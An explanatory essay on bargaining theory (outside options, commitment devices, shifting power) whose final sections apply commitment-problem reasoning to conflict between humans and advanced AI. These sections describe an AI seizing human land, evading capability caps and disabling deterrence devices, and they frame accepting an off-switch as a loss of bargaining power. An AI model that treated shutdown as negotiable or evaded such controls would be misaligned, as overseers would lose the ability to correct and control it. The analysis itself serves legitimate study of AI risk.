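Morita and Servátka (2018) tested whether buying an outside option is profitable and whether the other side resents it, in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*. The seller started with 10 tokens and could spend them on an outside option. The buyer then made a single offer from a pie of 100. If the seller refused, the buyer got nothing. A selfish buyer would offer exactly what the outside option was worth, or nothing if the seller had none, so every seller should have bought one.

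The 202 students who took part behaved differently.

| Outside option for sale | Sellers who bought it | Average offer if bought | Average offer if not bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| 35 | 57% | 43.9 | 38.1 |
| 65 | 84% | 56.2 | 45.1 |

The option of 25 cost 10 and raised the average offer by less than 2. The option of 35 raised the average offer by about 6, still less than the option cost. Only the option of 65 was clearly worth buying. A seller who had it could always get 65, while one who kept the 10 tokens and accepted the buyer's offer averaged about 55. Although the rules gave sellers a baseline of zero, buyers acted as if it were close to 40.

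As the seller's outside option grew, the amount buyers offered on top of it fell from 14.7 to 8.9 and then to −8.8. Buyers may have resented sellers who bought large options, or they may only have disliked giving away more than half. A second experiment separated these explanations by comparing sellers who chose their own option with sellers whose option a computer picked at random.

For options of 25 and 35, it made no significant difference whether the seller or the computer had chosen the option. For 65, buyers offered an average of 58.1 when the seller had chosen it and 64.8 when the computer had. They also rewarded restraint, offering 34.0 to sellers who could have bought an option but didn't, compared with 26.3 when the computer had left the seller without one. So buyers showed some resentment, but only of the option worth most of the pie. The experiment may understate this resentment,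 because buyers had to decide on an offer for each case before learning what had happened.

Resentment was costly for both sides. In the first experiment, a third of the sellers who had bought the option of 65 refused the offer they received. Each of these sellers then got 65 and the other side got nothing, when the two could have shared 100.

An alternative may also have little effect when more people are bargaining. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), investors demanded about six percentage points less from entrepreneurs who had an outside option. When an entrepreneur faced two investors, the difference was less than one point. Final deals tended towards the midpoint of the opening positions, so it probably helps to reveal a good alternative before the other side names its first figure.

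A weaker party can sometimes gain just because it could invest in a better outside option. Aköz, Anbarcı and Rong (2018) study a player who can make an offer before the other side improves its outside option. Suppose a firm and a worker are dividing 100. The firm makes all the offers, and the worker could spend 10 to raise her outside option from 20 to 50. If the firm waits until she has invested, it will have to pay her 50, which leaves her with 40 after her costs. If the firm offers her 40 now, she does just as well and the firm keeps 60 instead of 50. She gets 20 more than her original outside option without spending anything, as long as the firm believes that she would otherwise invest.

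Investing in secret may be less effective. De Magistris (2021), in *Investing in Outside Options in Bargaining*, considers a buyer who can search for another supplier without the seller knowing how hard he looked or what he found. If the bargaining favours the seller, the buyer gambles on a search that will find either an excellent alternative or a useless one. He leaves if it is excellent. Otherwise the seller charges him everything the good is worth to him, so the search never gets him better terms from that seller.

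If the seller can observe whether the buyer searches and the two can sign a contract beforehand, the best contract gives the buyer a low price for not searching. This suggests that a weaker party may be able to sell a promise not to look for alternatives, if the other side can check that it keeps the promise.

When both sides can invest, they may waste a great deal. In *Bargaining, bargaining power and the composition of investment with an outside option*, Bernhardt, Hwang and Krasa (2025) model two partners who invest in a joint project and in outside options they will never use. If one partner's contribution can easily replace the other's, equal bargaining power leads to the lowest output from the project and the highest spending on unused options. If replacement is easy enough, each of two equal partners would gain from having a little less bargaining power, probably because both would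 then spend less on outside options.

More power can also hurt a group of weaker parties. In *Collective hold-up*, Iaryczower and Oliveros study a principal who bargains with several agents one after another, such as a company that needs patents from several owners. If the principal is willing to pay a lot relative to what the agents gain from completing the project, strengthening the agents causes more delay and leaves them worse off. In *Bargaining Between Collaborators of a Stochastic Project*, Ning (2025) finds that outside options can also contribute to inefficiency between two firms when their bargaining power is uneven and the value of their joint project keeps changing.

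### Binding oneself in advance

A party can sometimes make an empty threat credible by raising what it would lose by backing down. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by limiting his own ability to compromise.

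The worker with 30 elsewhere could use the same method to get 65 by signing a contract to pay a third party 40 if she ever accepts less than 65. A wage of 64 would then be worth 24 to her, so she would leave for the 30, and the firm would do better to pay her 65.

The weak point is the third party, because the firm can offer that person a small sum to cancel the contract and threaten to let the talks fail otherwise, leaving them with nothing. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that the other side can't easily buy them all off.

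More natural commitments work in a similar way. Union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may tell their members that only incompetent negotiators would get less than $2. The leaders would then lose their jobs if they accepted less. A negotiator may have instructions that nobody can change in time. A union that deals with many firms can say that a concession to one would weaken it with all the others, but a firm that deals with only one union can't make that argument.

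All of these depend on the other side knowing about the commitment before it makes its own. If two people bargain by letter and each posts a final demand before receiving the other's, they may lose a deal that both wanted. According to Binmore and colleagues, Vincent Crawford analysed this danger in 1982 using a model in which neither side knows how much it will lose by backing down when it makes its demand. Talks can fail in this model, and increasing the loss from backing down doesn't necessarily make failure less likely.

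The stronger side can usually make commitments too, and may gain more from them. In Nash's 1953 theory of binding threats, a party gains half the difference between the loss its threat would inflict on the other side and the loss it would inflict on itself. The weaker party gains 3.5 from a threat that would leave it 5 worse off and the other side 12 worse off. But if the stronger side can threaten a loss of 30 while losing 5 itself, it gains 12.5. In the war example, if both sides bind themselves to fight unless they agree, the weaker party's share falls from 15 to 9.5. A weak party should therefore want commitments to be possible only if it can make them more easily than its opponent can.

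Commitments can also protect a fair division when the same two sides bargain repeatedly. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) studies two players who divide something new in every period. Each can commit to a demand, which slightly lowers that player's payoff, or stay flexible. If their commitments clash, they lose that period's gain. If both are flexible, they repeat their last division.

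Giving in once therefore hurts a party later, because it sets the terms for later periods. If past deals had no such effect, nobody would ever commit to demanding less than everything. When past deals do affect later ones, and the players are patient and give up little to make a commitment, there are equilibria in which both demand half in almost every period. The result gives a weaker party a reason to resist a bad "temporary" deal, but it doesn't show that resisting will get it half, because there are also wasteful equilibria and Pei's players are equally strong.

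### When power shifts after the deal

A deal that was fair when it was made may not last. *Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats* (2016) describes how better outside offers lead a couple, or a firm and its employee, to renegotiate their agreement. A partner can give up some income now to gain bargaining power later.

Suppose war is worth 70 to the dominant party, so it agrees to keep 70 and leave the weaker party 30. The dominant party then grows stronger, until war is worth 98.5 to it. It would now gain 28.5 by breaking the deal, so the deal survives only if it would also lose more than that by doing so. Otherwise the dominant party can demand new terms, and the weaker party's share falls to 1.5.

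A smaller penalty still helps. If the dominant party would lose 20 by breaking the deal, attacking is worth 78.5 to it and the weaker party can keep 21.5. Each unit of penalty protects one unit of the weaker party's share, up to the original 30. But the penalty has to be reliable. If it has only an even chance of taking effect, it must be worth more than 57 to protect the whole 30.

An expected loss of power can also cause a war before the loss happens. Besides hidden information, Fearon finds essentially one reason for rational opponents to fight, which is that they can't commit themselves to a deal. A rising power is dangerous because it can't commit itself not to use its strength later, not merely because it is rising.

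Suppose the parties divide 100 every year and have a discount factor of 0.9. A war now would give the weaker party an average of 20 a year from then on, and the dominant party 70. Both would prefer a permanent split of 25 and 75. But the weaker party expects to get only 1.5 a year from next year onwards, whatever the dominant party promises. Even if it received all 100 this year, peace would be worth an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 11.35 a year. That is less than the 20 it expects from war, so it does better to fight now, although it will probably lose.

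A slower shift makes peace possible. In the next table, the yearly amount the weaker party can expect falls from 20 to 1.5 in equal steps.

| Time the fall takes | Least the weaker party must get in the first year to prefer peace |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 186.5, which is impossible |
| 3 years | 75.5 |
| 10 years | 36.7 |

Goldstein applies this argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He notes, citing Powell, that commitment problems can cause war even when both sides know everything relevant. The declining side may attack before it is too late, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The rising side may expect this and attack first.

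He gives three reasons why AI might produce large and sudden shifts. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. They sometimes gain new abilities abruptly. And they may increasingly improve themselves, so that each advance speeds up the next. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* similarly argues that human governments might attack a rival close to developing superintelligent AI.

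Some compromises would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch and a right for AIs to improve themselves. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and humans who allow even limited self-improvement become weaker too. Similarly, two armies can agree to divide a territory, but whichever one gets the high ground can later take the rest.

### Making the settlement last

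The weaker party should usually settle before the shift, while its opponent still has something to fear from a war. But an early promise of 30 a year may be worth little after the shift. The only lasting gains are those the weaker party has already consumed or the other side can't take back. Leeson's African villagers protected themselves this way by taking payment in tobacco and alcohol. But people can't consume decades of food and housing in advance, and an AI that became strong enough could seize their land.

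Early payments may be better spent on protection. In the example where the AI's cost of fighting was 0.5, defences that raised this cost to 5 would raise the humans' claim from 1.5 to 6. But building defences also shifts power, so the dominant party might attack to stop them from being finished.

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. Slower growth could leave room for the yearly payments in the table above, and a permanent cap could reduce the penalty needed. If the dominant party's war payoff stopped at 80 instead of reaching 98.5, a penalty of just over 10 would protect the weaker party's 30. But someone has to enforce the cap, and an AI that wanted to grow would have reason to evade it. A system could also pass the limit before anyone noticed if its new abilities appeared suddenly and were hard to measure.

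He also suggests making conflict less attractive through shared institutions. AIs with property and contract rights could trade with humans and would lose that trade by fighting. AIs could become citizens of democracies or have a democratic state of their own, since democracies almost never go to war with each other. Giving AIs different designs and ties to different countries might make it harder for them to unite against humans.

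These measures seem most useful while the two sides still need each other. Trade is a weak deterrent if the AI can do the work itself. The record of peace between democracies comes entirely from human states and may not extend to AIs. Political rights would also give AIs more power, which could speed up the shift that those rights are supposed to make safe.

A penalty that triggers automatically avoids one problem with ordinary threats, because nobody has to decide to carry it out. Humans might, for example, build a device that would destroy computing equipment the AI needed if they stopped resetting the device. To protect a share of 30 after the shift described above, the AI would have to lose more than 28.5 if the device triggered. Few devices could do that much damage, and a more capable AI would be better at disabling them. An AI that expected to disable the device next year would have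 little reason to respect it after that. A false alarm could also destroy something valuable to both sides.

The weaker party also has to know that the penalty is real. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies people who make promises when only they know how much they would lose by breaking them. In one example, a borrower offers an interest rate, a lender decides how much to lend, and a court seizes the borrower's assets if the borrower defaults. By Li's formula, a borrower known to have assets of 0.75 gets a loan of 0.5 at 50% interest, while one known to have 0.39 gets 0.3 at 30%.

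If the lender can't tell the two borrowers apart, both get the smaller loan, because the poorer borrower would copy any offer that attracted a larger loan and then default. Li proves that, under a standard restriction on what the lender may believe, every borrower gets the terms that suit the least trustworthy one.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that would suffer heavily for breaking its word. Humans who can't verify this should treat it like an AI that would suffer very little, and the AI would lose the cooperation that its promise could have earned. Evidence that AIs are trustworthy on average doesn't help. An inspection helps only if it rules out the worst case, for instance by showing that this AI would lose at least 20 by breaking the deal. Li's model covers a single transaction. Some models of long relationships have the opposite result, because a party in them also keeps its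 word to preserve the relationship. An AI that expects to need nothing from humans in a few years has less reason to do that, so it is closer to Li's borrower.
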